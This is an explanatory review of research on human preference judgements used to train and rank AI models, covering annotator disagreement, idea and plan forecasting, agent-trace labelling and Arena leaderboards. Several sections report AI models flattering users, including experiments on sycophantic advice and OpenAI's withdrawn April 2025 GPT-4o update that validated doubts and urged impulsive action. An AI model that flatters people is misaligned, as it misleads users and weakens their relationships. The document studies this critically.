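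The results on code and facts also suggest that the errors came from the judge's limits rather than from the pairwise format. Developers missed security flaws both in pairs and in single programs, and web search made GPT-4o a better judge of the same pairs of texts. Wen's judges had three minutes, which is too short to read the passage, but the answer was already in it, so they needed more reading time rather than a later result. People without a time limit had found the right answers to the same questions. Other remedies, such as written critiques of each answer, also work by strengthening the judge.

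These scores measure only whether people chose the better output, so none of them would reflect information lost in the comparison itself, such as the missing margins that Whitfill and Slocum describe.

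## Studies that checked first judgements against later results

Some choices have no ground truth yet. For example, a person choosing between two business plans can only predict which will succeed. Researchers can test such predictions by recording the first judgement and later comparing it with what happened.

### Research ideas before and after execution

In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) compared first judgements of ideas for research on language models with later results. In an earlier study, they had collected proposals from human experts and from an AI system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Other experts scored the proposals from 1 to 10 without knowing their source, and gave the AI system's proposals higher scores.

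In the new study, 43 researchers each carried out one idea. They named the topics they preferred, such as factuality or safety, and then received a human or an AI idea at random, without being told which. Nineteen carried out human ideas and 24 carried out AI ideas. Each had three months to run the experiments and write a four-page paper, and they spent 103 hours on average. A group of 58 reviewers, who also didn't know the source of the ideas, then wrote four or five reviews of each project. The average scores were:

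| Criterion | Human ideas, before → after | AI ideas, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 → 4.90 | 5.78 → 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 → 4.48 | 5.65 → 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 → 4.78 | 6.00 → 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 → 3.97 | 5.38 → 3.41 |

The AI ideas began 1.17 points ahead on effectiveness and finished 0.66 points behind. Their score fell 1.83 points more than that of the other ideas, which is a statistically significant difference (p = 0.003, where p is the probability of a difference at least this large if the two kinds of idea were really equal). The final 0.66-point deficit is not significant when each idea counts once (p = 0.27).

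Si and colleagues say the falls in score are easier to compare because subtracting an idea's first score from its second removes differences in quality between ideas. On effectiveness, the subtraction removed very little noise, because the correlation between first and second scores was weak for AI ideas (0.17) and near zero for human ideas (0.02). The difference between the AI and human falls is significant mainly because it adds the AI ideas' early lead to their later deficit, which makes it nearly three times as large as the deficit alone.

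The safer conclusion is that the AI ideas lost their early advantage after execution, and it remains open whether the human ideas were better. The human ideas score significantly higher on effectiveness after execution if all 181 reviews count separately, but the reviews of one project all concern the same idea, carried out by the same person. A single experiment that goes badly by chance therefore lowers four or five scores.

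The low correlations also mean the first scores hardly predicted which AI ideas, or which human ideas, would turn out well. With so few projects, though, a moderate correlation could exist without showing up in the data.

### Why the scores fell

The researchers made about as many changes to the AI ideas as to the human ones, an average of 3.1 and 2.9 per idea. Si and colleagues let them change the details of an experiment but not the proposed method. One AI proposal needed a dataset that didn't exist. Six others included tests with human judges, such as native speakers rating the model's output. The researchers replaced these tests with automatic scoring to save time and money. In at least one case, the planned human test had been a major reason for the idea's high excitement score. But when Si and colleagues left out these six ideas, the difference between the AI and human ideas' falls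 in effectiveness grew slightly, from 1.83 to 1.87 points.

The AI ideas may also have been executed less carefully. People spent 94 hours on them on average, compared with 113 on human ideas, but reviewers gave both groups' code the same average mark and found the papers about equally faithful to the original proposals. The second set of reviewers may also have been stricter with everyone, which would explain why even the human ideas lost 0.63 points overall, but not why the AI ideas lost 1.98.

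The reviewers' comments suggest that they judged the ideas too early and also missed some problems. In the first round, reviewers often praised an idea on the condition that the experiments would work. One admitted that the outcome was "pretty hard to predict". In the second round, they had the results, which showed that many of the methods barely beat simpler ones. They also complained that methods needed a lot of computation and had not been compared with some earlier methods. A careful reader could have spotted some of these problems in the proposal.

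The second scores are still opinions, though better informed than the first. All the ideas were about prompting language models, and the AI ideas came from a 2024 model, so the study is better evidence about early judgement than about how good today's models are at research.

### Comparing two ideas before the result exists

Si's reviewers scored each idea separately, so the study tests foresight rather than the pairwise format. Comparing ideas in pairs would have corrected part of their error, because being equally overoptimistic about two proposals doesn't affect the choice between them. The 0.63 points that both groups lost overall would have cancelled out this way.

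The remaining 1.35 points of optimism applied only to the AI ideas, so they would not have cancelled out in a side-by-side comparison. A reviewer comparing an average proposal from each group would have favoured the AI idea by 0.79 points. After reading the finished papers, the same reviewer would have favoured the human idea by 0.56 points. Judges can report only what they expect at the time, whether they choose between proposals or score them. A reward model trained on their early choices would learn to give higher scores to whatever makes a proposal look promising.

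Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, tested such early choices by asking experts which of two competing methods from published papers had performed better on a set of standard tests. Five experts judged each of 45 pairs from written descriptions, spending about nine minutes on each, and their majority vote was right for 48.9% of the pairs. With so few pairs, the result is compatible with a true accuracy of anywhere from about 35% to 63%.

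The experts matched their own majority 75% of the time, only slightly above the 69% expected from five people tossing coins. They also tended to choose the more mathematically complex method when it was the worse one.

Judging too early was not the only reason the experts failed. Wen, Si and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 earlier pairs and gave it a tool for finding related papers. It then picked the better method in 77% of 1,585 new pairs. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) reports almost the same accuracy for a much smaller model. The descriptions and earlier papers must therefore contain clues to the outcome. On the 45 pairs that the experts judged, the trained system was right 64.4% of the time. It got seven more pairs right than the experts did, a difference that could easily be luck.

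Experts have done better on a related task in neuroscience. In *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (2024), they saw two versions of a study's abstract, one altered, and picked the original 63.4% of the time. That task may be easier because the expert sees the true result and only has to recognise it.

### Choosing a plan and then using one

*A Good Plan is Hard to Find* (Balepur, Shu and colleagues, 2025) compared people's choices between two plans with measurements of how much the plans helped. The 126 participants answered multi-step mathematics and trivia questions using a calculator or a search engine. For each question, a participant saw two step-by-step plans written by a language model and chose the one that seemed more likely to help, or called it a tie. The software then assigned one of the two plans at random, regardless of the participant's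 choice. A plan counted as helpful if people who followed it answered quickly and were correct on the first attempt, after statistical adjustment for their skill.

The plan most people preferred was also the more helpful one in 52.0% of mathematics pairs and 55.7% of trivia pairs, counting ties as half. Both rates are little better than the 50% expected from guessing.

Those figures probably understate how well people can predict which plan will help more. Only about seven people followed each plan, so chance sometimes decided which plan counted as more helpful, which pulls any predictor's measured accuracy towards 50%. The clear gap in results between the better and worse plans, which Balepur and colleagues cite in reply, doesn't rule this out, because they sorted the plans by those same results and would have found a gap even between identical plans.

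Two other findings support their conclusion. When a GPT-4o agent carried out the same trivia plans, the plan that helped it more also helped people more in 62.7% of pairs, so the measure of helpfulness is not just noise. The researchers also found that people who happened to receive the plan they had chosen were about as accurate and fast as people who received the other one. This comparison doesn't require determining which plan was better.

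Some of the failures were hard to foresee. One trivia question asked which country invented the sport played by a team called the Auckland Aces. Most people preferred a plan that looked this up in a single search, but when one participant tried it, the search engine returned an irrelevant page. The other plan split the search into two steps, and everyone who used it succeeded. In a basketball problem, most people preferred a plan that used a player's total points over 15 games rather than her average per game. Only 30% of those who followed it got the right answer on the first attempt, compared with 100% of those who followed the other plan. That problem did not require a search engine, so a person who worked through both plans could have noticed that one was easier to follow.

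People also preferred shorter plans, although in mathematics a plan's length didn't predict whether it helped. Balepur and colleagues therefore want developers to train models on what happens when people use an answer. Other researchers have tried training on simulated results.

These results arrived within three minutes. *Edustories* (2026) covers outcomes that took longer. Experts judged real classroom cases one at a time, predicting how each had turned out, and were right in 57% to 64% of cases. Most of their mistakes were failures they took for short-term successes.

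### Flattering advice and the willingness to apologise

For personal advice, an answer's effect on the user can matter more than whether its predictions come true. AI models often flatter users or agree with them too readily, a tendency called sycophancy. OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in 2025 because of it. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reported two experiments on the effects of sycophancy, with 1,604 people. The version published in *Science* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) added a third experiment, which brought the total to 2,405 people.

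In the first experiment, 804 people imagined themselves in a dispute taken from an internet forum, where readers had decided that the person asking for advice was in the wrong. Each participant read one AI reply, which either took that person's side or agreed with the forum's readers. In the second, 800 people described a real conflict from their own lives and discussed it with GPT-4o for eight rounds. The researchers had instructed the model to treat the participant's behaviour as either justified or unjustified. In the added experiment, the researchers repeated the first with 801 people and told some of them that the reply came from a human.

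In the two original experiments, people rated the flattering replies about 9% higher in quality and said they were 13% more likely to use the AI again for similar questions. Their willingness to repair the relationship, for example by apologising or changing their behaviour, was 28% lower in the first experiment, 10% lower in the conversations about real conflicts, and 21% lower in the added experiment. In the added experiment, it made no significant difference whether people thought a human or an AI had written the reply. In letters to the other person in the dispute, 50% of those who had received flattering replies apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of the others.

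These ratings were of single replies or conversations, not comparisons between two. Users could read all of the flattering text, but their ratings did not measure how the advice would affect the relationship. The other person in the relationship, such as a friend who never gets an apology, did not rate the chatbot.

However, participants rated the AI and their willingness to make amends in the same session, and nobody checked later whether they had apologised. In the real conflicts, no independent judge decided who was at fault, so some participants may have been right not to apologise.

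The experiments also lacked a neutral AI. They compared an AI that approved of the user with one that disapproved, so part of the difference may come from criticism making people more apologetic. Cheng and colleagues explain that people often took supposedly neutral replies as approval.

### Three weeks with a flattering chatbot

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) included a neutral AI and followed people for longer. The team, which included Cheng and Lee, assigned 1,364 people to a flattering AI, a neutral one, a challenging one or none. Those with an AI had 12 conversations with it over three weeks. The researchers chose personal topics where uncritical approval could do harm, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep.

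After each conversation, people with the flattering AI felt better and found it more helpful than those with the neutral one. Over the three weeks, though, they were less satisfied with their social lives (5.51 versus 5.70 on a seven-point scale). They spent as much time with other people as the neutral group did, and there was no measurable difference in emotional well-being or intellectual humility.

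The drop in satisfaction is small, and Ibrahim and colleagues had preregistered that measure as exploratory. In a separate experiment with 1,099 people, one conversation with the flattering AI did not make people blame the other person more, or consider that person's perspective less, than one with the neutral AI did. This makes it more likely that the disapproving AI caused part of the effect in the earlier experiments, although the researchers didn't measure willingness to apologise in this one.

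The team also asked 500 other people to talk briefly with each of the three AIs, without labels, and pick the one they would most like to keep talking to. The flattering AI won 54.6% of the votes, compared with the third expected by chance. People who chose it were more likely to say it understood them best, but no more likely to say its advice was the most useful.

The choice resembles a pairwise comparison with a third option, and a developer who trained on such votes would reward flattery. But the researchers followed a different group of people for three weeks, so the two experiments show that the more popular style had a small negative effect on average, not that the people who preferred it would have experienced that effect. Ibrahim and colleagues don't know whether the effect would grow or level off over months of use.

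## What disagreement among annotators shows

Si's reviewers could read the finished papers, and Balepur's participants could try out the plans, but most preference data has no later result or ground truth to check it against. Developers instead report inter-annotator agreement, which is how often different annotators give the same label to the same item. Agreement is often low for comparisons of chatbot answers. Some researchers take that as a sign of careless work, and others as a sign that people want different things.

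### Agreement and chance

Say that two annotators compare 100 pairs of answers and make the same choice in 70. That sounds respectable, but suppose each of them picks answer A 80% of the time. If they chose without reading, both would pick A in 64% of pairs (0.8 × 0.8) and both would pick B in 4% (0.2 × 0.2), so they would agree on 68% by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by measuring how far the annotators get from chance agreement towards perfect agreement:

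κ = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance) = (0.70 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.06

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. If each annotator picks A half the time, chance agreement is 50%, so an observed agreement of 70% gives a kappa of 0.40.

When annotators also say how strongly they prefer an answer, researchers often use a weighted kappa, which counts large disagreements more heavily than small ones. If there are more than two annotators, or some haven't judged every item, researchers can use a related statistic, Krippendorff's alpha. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (Kraus and Kroll, 2025) recommends such statistics over raw percentages, though developers can't learn from them why the annotators disagreed.

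### Why two people choose differently

Two annotators may disagree because one was careless, because the instructions didn't make the criterion clear, because they value different things, or because they have no real preference but had to choose. Better supervision can reduce carelessness and better instructions can clarify the criterion, but neither will make people want the same answer.

In *Tracing How Annotators Think*, de Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025) tested whether annotators who disagree are reading carelessly. They blurred the text of 1,000 pairs of chatbot answers, so that annotators had to move the mouse over the words to read them. Three people judged each pair, and their agreement was low, with an alpha of 0.25. Annotators who disagreed had read nearly the same share of the words as those who agreed (57% compared with 58%). But they read more slowly and were more likely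 to have gone back and forth between the two answers, so disagreement was associated with hesitation rather than skimming. The result may not carry over to ordinary annotation work, where nobody tracks the mouse.

An unclear criterion is harder to detect. As Ghafouri and colleagues point out, one annotator may take "helpful" to mean informative and another emotionally supportive. Each may apply their own meaning consistently, so asking them the same question again wouldn't expose the problem.

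Values matter most on social and political subjects. *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026), a survey of research on annotator disagreement, cites a study in which community members labelled gang-related language differently from academic annotators. It also cites evidence that demographic differences explain little of the disagreement on less sensitive tasks, such as judging whether two words are similar.

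People can also accept several answers to the same question. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) give the example of Malaysia's independence, which can be dated to 1957, when Malaya became independent, or to 1963, when it joined with Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore to form Malaysia. They asked 20 Malaysians to judge single answers as acceptable or not, with three people judging three answers to each of 107 prompts. For 79% of the prompts, two or more answers were each acceptable to at least two of the three people.

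That figure is weaker evidence than it seems, because participants accepted 65% of all answers. Had they approved answers at random at that rate, about 80% of prompts would have had two or more answers with majority support. The study does show that people often find more than one answer acceptable, which a forced choice can't record, though they might still prefer one of them.

### What people disagree about in chatbot answers

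In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) looked for the causes of disagreement in two datasets. In one, MultiPref, four annotators compared each of about 10,000 pairs of answers. Annotators favoured opposite answers in 39% of the pairs, even after the researchers set aside pairs on which nobody had more than a slight preference. Agreement, measured by weighted kappa, was 0.27.

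For Nvidia's HelpSteer2 dataset, three to five annotators scored each answer separately, on a scale of 1 to 5. When the researchers converted the scores into preferences, annotators favoured opposite answers in 24% of pairs, and the weighted kappa was 0.39. The two datasets used different annotators and different answers, so this doesn't show that scores are more reliable than comparisons.

The researchers then read samples of the disputed pairs and recorded what seemed to have divided the annotators. A pair could have several causes. The most common were:

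| Apparent cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and amount of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Layout, such as lists and headings | 20% | 32% |
| A request open to several readings | 20% | 22% |
| Taste in writing | 14% | 22% |
| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |
| Two different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |

In one ambiguous request, the user told the chatbot to pretend to be a PostgreSQL database server. In one answer, the chatbot described itself as a robust and scalable server, while in the other it displayed a command prompt and waited for input.

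Zhang and colleagues' method can't establish their conclusion that most disagreements come from individual taste rather than annotators' mistakes. They inferred the causes from the answers, which don't show whether an annotator clicked carelessly. Nearly any two answers differ in length or layout, so someone looking for a reason for the disagreement will usually find one. When three of the researchers independently classified the same pairs, their kappa was just under 0.6.

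Zhang and colleagues' tests of reward models are more convincing. If annotators split evenly over a pair, a reward model should give the two answers similar scores. They checked whether a small difference in score could identify the disputed pairs, and standard reward models did slightly worse than guessing, even when trained on every annotator's choice instead of the majority's. A reward model that predicted a range of scores for each answer identified disputed pairs better than standard ones and predicted individual choices about as well.

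A language model trained on standard pairwise preference data may learn to give everyone long answers even when half its users would prefer short ones.

### Disputed labels, identical rankings

In August 2026, Jha (2026), in *Whose Gold?*, reanalysed MultiPref by type of annotator. Each pair had been through the hands of two crowd workers and two experts, and the two experts gave different verdicts on 50.1% of pairs. (A verdict could be A, B or a tie.)

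Jha compared the two groups on the 2,885 pairs where the two experts agreed with each other and the two crowd workers also agreed with each other. The experts' verdict still differed from the crowd workers' on 23.6% of these pairs, and on 9.2% the two groups chose opposite winners. Yet when Jha ranked the dataset's six chatbots by how often they won, both groups' choices produced the same order.

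Replacing experts with crowd workers can change many individual verdicts but barely affect a ranking, because the ranking averages thousands of comparisons. Suppose a chatbot appears in 1,000 comparisons, and the replacement turns 50 of its wins into losses and 45 of its losses into wins. The verdict changes in 95 comparisons, but the chatbot's win rate falls by only half a percentage point.

The identical order was also partly due to luck. Two of the six chatbots were only 0.8 points apart and had a 38% chance of swapping places. Jha estimates that changing the annotators would alter a ranking of six chatbots 28% of the time, a ranking of ten 86% of the time, and a ranking of twenty almost always. These estimates assume that the chatbots' win rates are evenly spaced over the same range.

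Jha expects the disagreements to do more damage in training, where a reward model learns from individual pairs, but didn't test this. Because the model learns from many pairs, random disagreements should partly cancel out, but a consistent difference between the groups, such as one group's stronger preference for long answers, would not.

### Experts comparing long reports

Experts also often disagree when they compare longer work and take their time. Hwang, Naik and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, hired five experts, four of them with doctorates, to judge research reports written by AI systems. For each computer science question, an expert spent 45 to 50 minutes reading reports from three systems and awarding them gold, silver and bronze medals, with ties allowed. The researchers split the rankings into 600 pairs, each judged by two experts, who agreed on 55.0%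 of them.

Many of the disagreements were between a tie and a narrow win. The paper reports that agreement rises from 55.0% to 82.9% if these cases get half credit. But half credit could raise agreement to at most 77.5%, so the 82.9% was probably calculated with full credit. If so, the experts picked opposite winners in about 17% of pairs.

Hwang and colleagues tested whether these preferences could validate a benchmark in which a language model grades the reports. They used Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. Tau between the benchmark and the experts was 0.40 for ranking whole systems and 0.25 for individual reports. When they used only the pairs on which the experts agreed, these figures rose to 0.60 and 0.36. They conclude that pairwise preferences are suitable for ranking systems but not for assessing single reports. Averaging over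 reports would produce a difference in this direction, though six systems are a small basis for the comparison.

The experts also valued different qualities. One expert's choices most closely followed their own ratings of relevance and coverage, while another gave more weight to whether citations supported the claims. The instructions told them to use their own preferences, so neither was making a mistake.

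More expertise didn't bring people closer to the benchmark. The benchmark matched experts' preferences in 65.0% of 60 pairs of reports on questions near their field, and in 57.3% of 75 pairs on questions they had written about their own research. With so few pairs, that gap could easily be due to chance. In a follow-up that may help explain it, experts reviewed cases where the language model had disagreed with them about whether a passage was relevant. They more often accepted the model's judgment on questions near their field, and more often called the matter subjective on their own questions.

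Agreement also depends on how similar the systems are. The experts agreed much more when the researchers restricted the comparison to one strong, one middling and one weak system. Agreement measured on one set of systems is therefore a poor guide to agreement on another.

### The same person, three days later

Differences in values can't explain why people disagree with themselves. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (October 2026) reports a study in which participants compared two answers to questions from their own ChatGPT histories, one that drew on personal information about them and one that didn't. Ten participants came back three days later and judged 75 of the pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 68.0% of cases.

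People who judge each pair twice might make the same choice in 68% of pairs. This would happen if each person had a favourite in every pair and picked it 80% of the time, since they would choose it twice in 64% of pairs (0.8 × 0.8) and reject it twice in 4% (0.2 × 0.2). It would also happen if people had a firm preference in 36% of pairs and tossed a coin in the rest, since half of the coin tosses would match. We therefore can't tell from the 68% alone whether people have a weak preference in every pair or no preference in many of them.

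If four annotators preferred the same answer in each pair but picked it only 80% of the time, they would fail to be unanimous on 59% of pairs. The disagreements in MultiPref could therefore have arisen without any difference in taste, although the 80% figure comes from different people and answers, and the calculation leaves out ties.

People were more consistent when they felt strongly. They chose the same answer again in 73.9% of the 46 pairs where they had called it much better, and in 58.6% of the 29 pairs where they had called it slightly better. These samples are small, so the difference is only suggestive. The researchers also selected pairs whose answers differed substantially, and people might be less consistent on more ordinary pairs. The result is roughly in line with an earlier finding, cited by Xu and Jurgens, that annotators contradict themselves about 25% of the time across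 four language tasks.

### Labels with no preference behind them

At the ICML conference in 2026, Ghafouri and colleagues argued that some labels don't reflect a preference. They borrow the term "non-attitude" from the political scientist Philip Converse, who found in 1964 that people asked the same political question months apart often gave almost unrelated answers. Many seemed to have answered without having an opinion. Similarly, an annotator who doesn't care which of two greetings a chatbot uses still has to select an answer.

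Their data are ratings of single chatbot answers rather than comparisons. In the PRISM dataset, they found 683 cases in which the same person scored two nearly identical exchanges. In 20% of these cases, the scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100. One person saw a chatbot answer "Hello" with a standard greeting three times and rated the replies 10, 50 and 100.

The researchers examined 44 of the inconsistent cases in which the exchange was identical both times, and classified 25 as non-attitudes. They attributed another 14 to preferences people made up on the spot. For instance, one person rated a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model 87 the first time and 54 the second, perhaps because it first seemed balanced and later evasive. These counts cover only ratings already found to be inconsistent, so they don't show how common non-attitudes are. The classification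 also depends on the researchers' view of which exchanges a person could reasonably care about.

In a second dataset, PluriHarms, people rated how harmful requests were. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a differently worded request for much the same thing. Across three sets of equivalent requests, 16.7% of paired ratings differed by more than 30 points.

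Removing the less consistent annotators changed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of requests, because the consistent ones gave higher ratings. Ghafouri and colleagues take this as evidence that inconsistency biases the data towards leniency, but the test itself may produce this pattern. Someone who rates almost every dangerous request between 90 and 100 cannot be inconsistent by 15 points, so the test will tend to class severe raters as consistent. The researchers acknowledge that nobody has yet shown that removing inconsistent annotators produces a better reward model.

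The best reply to Ghafouri and colleagues' argument is that inconsistency can be informative. If a person picks A over B three times in four, that is a weak preference for A, and the Bradley-Terry model represents it as one. They accept this for weak preferences, but object that the same formula can't be used to tell when there is no preference to measure, or when the choice depends on something irrelevant, such as the wording of the question.

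The reply works better for comparisons than for ratings. If people with no preference choose at random between two greetings, each greeting wins about half the time, and a reward model with enough data will score them equally. Such labels waste money but do little harm unless an irrelevant feature sways the choice the same way each time. In the mouse-tracking experiment, de Langis and colleagues found no tendency to favour the first or second answer, so order doesn't seem to have had this effect. Length is more likely to have it, since annotators as a group often favour longer answers.

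Classic preference reversals, such as choosing one bet and pricing another higher, are a different matter, because people repeat them reliably.

### Completed tasks and root causes

Disagreement is much lower for some judgements about AI agents. In *CUA-Recovery*, Hu, Li and colleagues (2026) had graduate students check whether agents had completed computer tasks, such as placing an order or adding events to a calendar. The students judged one record at a time, with every action and screenshot available, and marked each item on a checklist as passed or failed. For three agents, two students agreed on whether the whole task was complete in 97.7%, 89.2% and 98.6% of cases.

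The corresponding kappas were 0.88, 0.77 and 0.86. The agent with 98.6% agreement failed nearly all its tasks, so students who marked everything as a failure would have agreed almost as often. That is why its kappa is no higher than that of the agent with 97.7% agreement.

Finding where an agent went wrong is harder. In *LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026), 22 graduate students read records of failed tasks, which averaged 156 steps, and looked for the root cause, meaning the earliest step that introduced a decisive error the agent never repaired. In one record, a travel-planning system mistook the nightly price of a room for the price of two nights. It later fixed a separate mistake in the budget but left the room price uncorrected.

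Two students named the same step in 40.3% of comparisons and came within five steps of each other in 50.3%. In 38.1%, their answers were more than 20 steps apart. They agreed more often on which part of the system was responsible, such as the planner, naming the same part in 66.1% of comparisons.

*ATBench* (2026) covers questions of intermediate difficulty. Three graduate students classified 50 unsafe agent records, and the researchers compared their answers with the final labels:

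| Question about a single record | Agreement | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Did the agent complete the task? | 89.2–98.6% | Hu and colleagues |
| What kind of harm could result? | 84.7% | *ATBench* |
| In what way did the agent fail? | 67.3% | *ATBench* |
| Which part of the system was responsible? | 66.1% | *LongRCA Bench* |
| Which step was the root cause? | 40.3% | *LongRCA Bench* |

The percentages exaggerate the differences, because some questions have far more possible answers than others. Two people picking steps at random from a 156-step record would agree less than 1% of the time, so 40.3% is well above chance. The two experts in MultiPref had only three verdicts to choose from and agreed on about half the pairs.

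Still, the questions differ in ways that would affect agreement. With a checklist, the annotator knows what to look for, and the evidence that an agent placed an order is usually in one part of the record. To find a root cause, an annotator has to trace an error back through the record and decide at each point whether the task could still have succeeded. In the failures that Hu and colleagues examined, the error typically became visible 17 steps after the agent made it, and in most cases only at the last step. An annotator who compared two short excerpts would usually have seen nothing wrong.

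None of these studies used pairwise comparison, so they can't show whether the format raises or lowers agreement. They do show that length alone doesn't prevent agreement. Hu and colleagues' students also read long records, but they had a specific question to answer about each one.

### Why agreement doesn't establish accuracy

If a question has one right answer, two annotators who disagree can't both be right, so disagreement limits their average accuracy. The students in *LongRCA Bench* agreed on the root cause 40.3% of the time. Even if every answer they agreed on was correct, they were right at most about 70% of the time on average (40.3% plus half of the remaining 59.7%). The researchers had two experts review the disagreements before settling on the final labels.

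Agreement among annotators does not guarantee any minimum level of accuracy. Two annotators who always trust the more fluent answer will agree on every pair, including pairs where the fluent answer is false. The developers who overlooked security flaws in code mostly agreed that the two programs were equally secure.

Researchers can also raise agreement without making the labels any better. Kraus and Kroll describe a study of television violence in which the researchers worked hard to get their coders to agree. They succeeded, but the resulting scheme put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category of violence as *Walker, Texas Ranger*, a crime action series.

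Annotators may also agree because they started from the same draft. *Failure as a Process* (2026) reports kappas of 0.78 to 0.94 for labels describing how coding agents failed, including when the error began and what caused it. But both annotators started from a draft by Claude Opus 4.6. They checked it against the full record, and some of their agreement may be due to the records being much shorter than those in *LongRCA Bench*. Still, if the draft named a plausible but wrong step and neither annotator noticed, they would have agreed on the mistake.

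People can misjudge even whether an agent completed a task. For *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026), an expert rechecked 30 agent runs that annotators of an earlier dataset had marked as successful, and judged that eight had failed. In one of the eight, the agent had to find the item whose picture was a screenshot of a desktop computer. It chose a listing with a screenshot from a phone, and the original annotator accepted it.

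The same caution applies to claims that an automated judge agrees with people. Jha had three language models judge pairs from MultiPref, and all three agreed more often with the crowd workers than with the experts, by 4 to 7 percentage points. A developer could therefore make any of these models look better by checking it against crowd workers instead of experts. The data don't show which group was right when they picked opposite winners, and many of those pairs, such as two equally accurate answers of different lengths, may have no right answer.

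## Evidence from deployed chatbots and public leaderboards

Users of public chatbots judge answers to their own questions, whereas paid annotators judge answers to other people's. Companies use these users' reactions to train new versions and decide which ones to release, and public leaderboards use them to rank models.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it flattered users. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The release ran from Thursday 24 April to Friday 25 April. By Sunday the company could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before every conversation.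 On Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including changes to how the model used memory of past conversations, fresher data and user feedback. One change added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. OpenAI trains its models on a weighted mix of rewards for qualities such as being correct, safe and well liked. It believes the changes together weakened the primary reward, which had kept flattery in check.

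For example, suppose the primary reward gives a frank answer 3 points and a flattering one 2, while users' thumbs ratings give them 1 and 3. If the thumbs ratings make up a fifth of the total, the frank answer wins by 2.6 to 2.2. If they make up two fifths, the flattering answer wins by 2.4 to 2.2, even though the primary reward still scores the frank answer one point higher.

OpenAI's tests before the release mostly gave good results. The model did well on fixed sets of test questions, and the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about tone and style than flattery, and no test at that stage measured sycophancy. OpenAI gave more weight to the users' reactions than to the testers' impressions, which it later called the wrong decision. The choice was harder at the time than it looks now.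 Interconnects, a newsletter about AI research, points out that odd behaviour is common in new models, is hard to pin down and feels risky to act on.

OpenAI knows firsthand what it changed, what its tests showed and why it went ahead, but its explanation of the cause is an inference, which it marks with phrases such as "we believe" and "likely". It reports no experiment comparing the model trained with and without the thumbs reward, which it would need to establish the cause. It also says that memory made the flattery worse in some cases, but that it has no evidence of a broad effect.

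OpenAI's two accounts aren't fully consistent either. In the first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and described learning from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as part of how it normally shapes its models. In the second, it described the reward based on those ratings as an addition made in this update. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) was surprised that the data seemed to be new to training, since OpenAI had been collecting it for a couple of years. Earlier models may have learned from the ratings in some other way, but outsiders can't check.

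### Thumbs, side-by-side choices and A/B tests

A thumbs-up or thumbs-down rates a single answer, without a second one for comparison. OpenAI says that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, so these ratings are good at catching answers that annoy people. But a user whose weak business plan was just warmly praised has no reason to click thumbs-down. Ratings also come only from users who bother to click, and they may differ from those who don't.

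If the same user saw the praise next to a frank list of the plan's problems, he might recognise it as flattery. A pairwise comparison is therefore more likely to expose sycophancy than a thumbs-up or thumbs-down rating of a single answer. But he might still choose the praise, as many people did in the experiments on flattering advice, and he cannot tell from either answer whether the business will fail.

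An A/B test gives one group of users the new model and another the old one. If the company assigns users at random, a difference between the groups comes from the update, not from who the users are. Such a test can detect effects that no individual would notice, but only in what the company measures. OpenAI measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, choices in side-by-side comparisons and patterns of use. It had also trained the model to earn thumbs-up, then counted thumbs-up as evidence that the model was better. A longer test that asked people about decisions they had come to regret might have revealed harm, but no test of the whole update could have shown which part caused it.

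The episode is weak evidence against pairwise comparison, because the new reward came from votes on single answers. It is better evidence that ratings can mislead when people enjoy being agreed with and rate advice before acting on it.

OpenAI promised changes, mostly to how it decides whether to release a model. Problems with hallucination, deception, reliability or personality can now block a launch even when A/B tests look good. The company also promised to test for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing, let volunteers try some models early and publish known limitations. In its first account, it also said it would revise its feedback to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction.

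### How Arena turns votes into a ranking

The best-known public leaderboard began at the University of California, Berkeley in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, was later renamed LMArena and is now called Arena. A visitor types a request, receives answers from two unnamed models and votes for one or declares a tie. By June 2026, the site had more than ten million monthly users and had collected over 82 million votes, according to Arena (2026).

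Simply counting wins would favour models that happened to meet weak opponents. Arena therefore fits a Bradley-Terry model to all the votes and converts the result to a scale like the one used in chess:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(score of A − score of B)/400))

A model with a 100-point lead over another should win 64% of the time, but the leads at the top are far smaller. In the week of 16 to 22 November 2026, the first three models on the text leaderboard, all from Google, scored 1527, 1520 and 1513, according to *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly summary on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. A model with a seven-point lead should win 51% of the time. Two such models would need about 9,500 direct votes before the 95% margin of error excluded an even match. The models in seventh to tenth place were within two points of one another.

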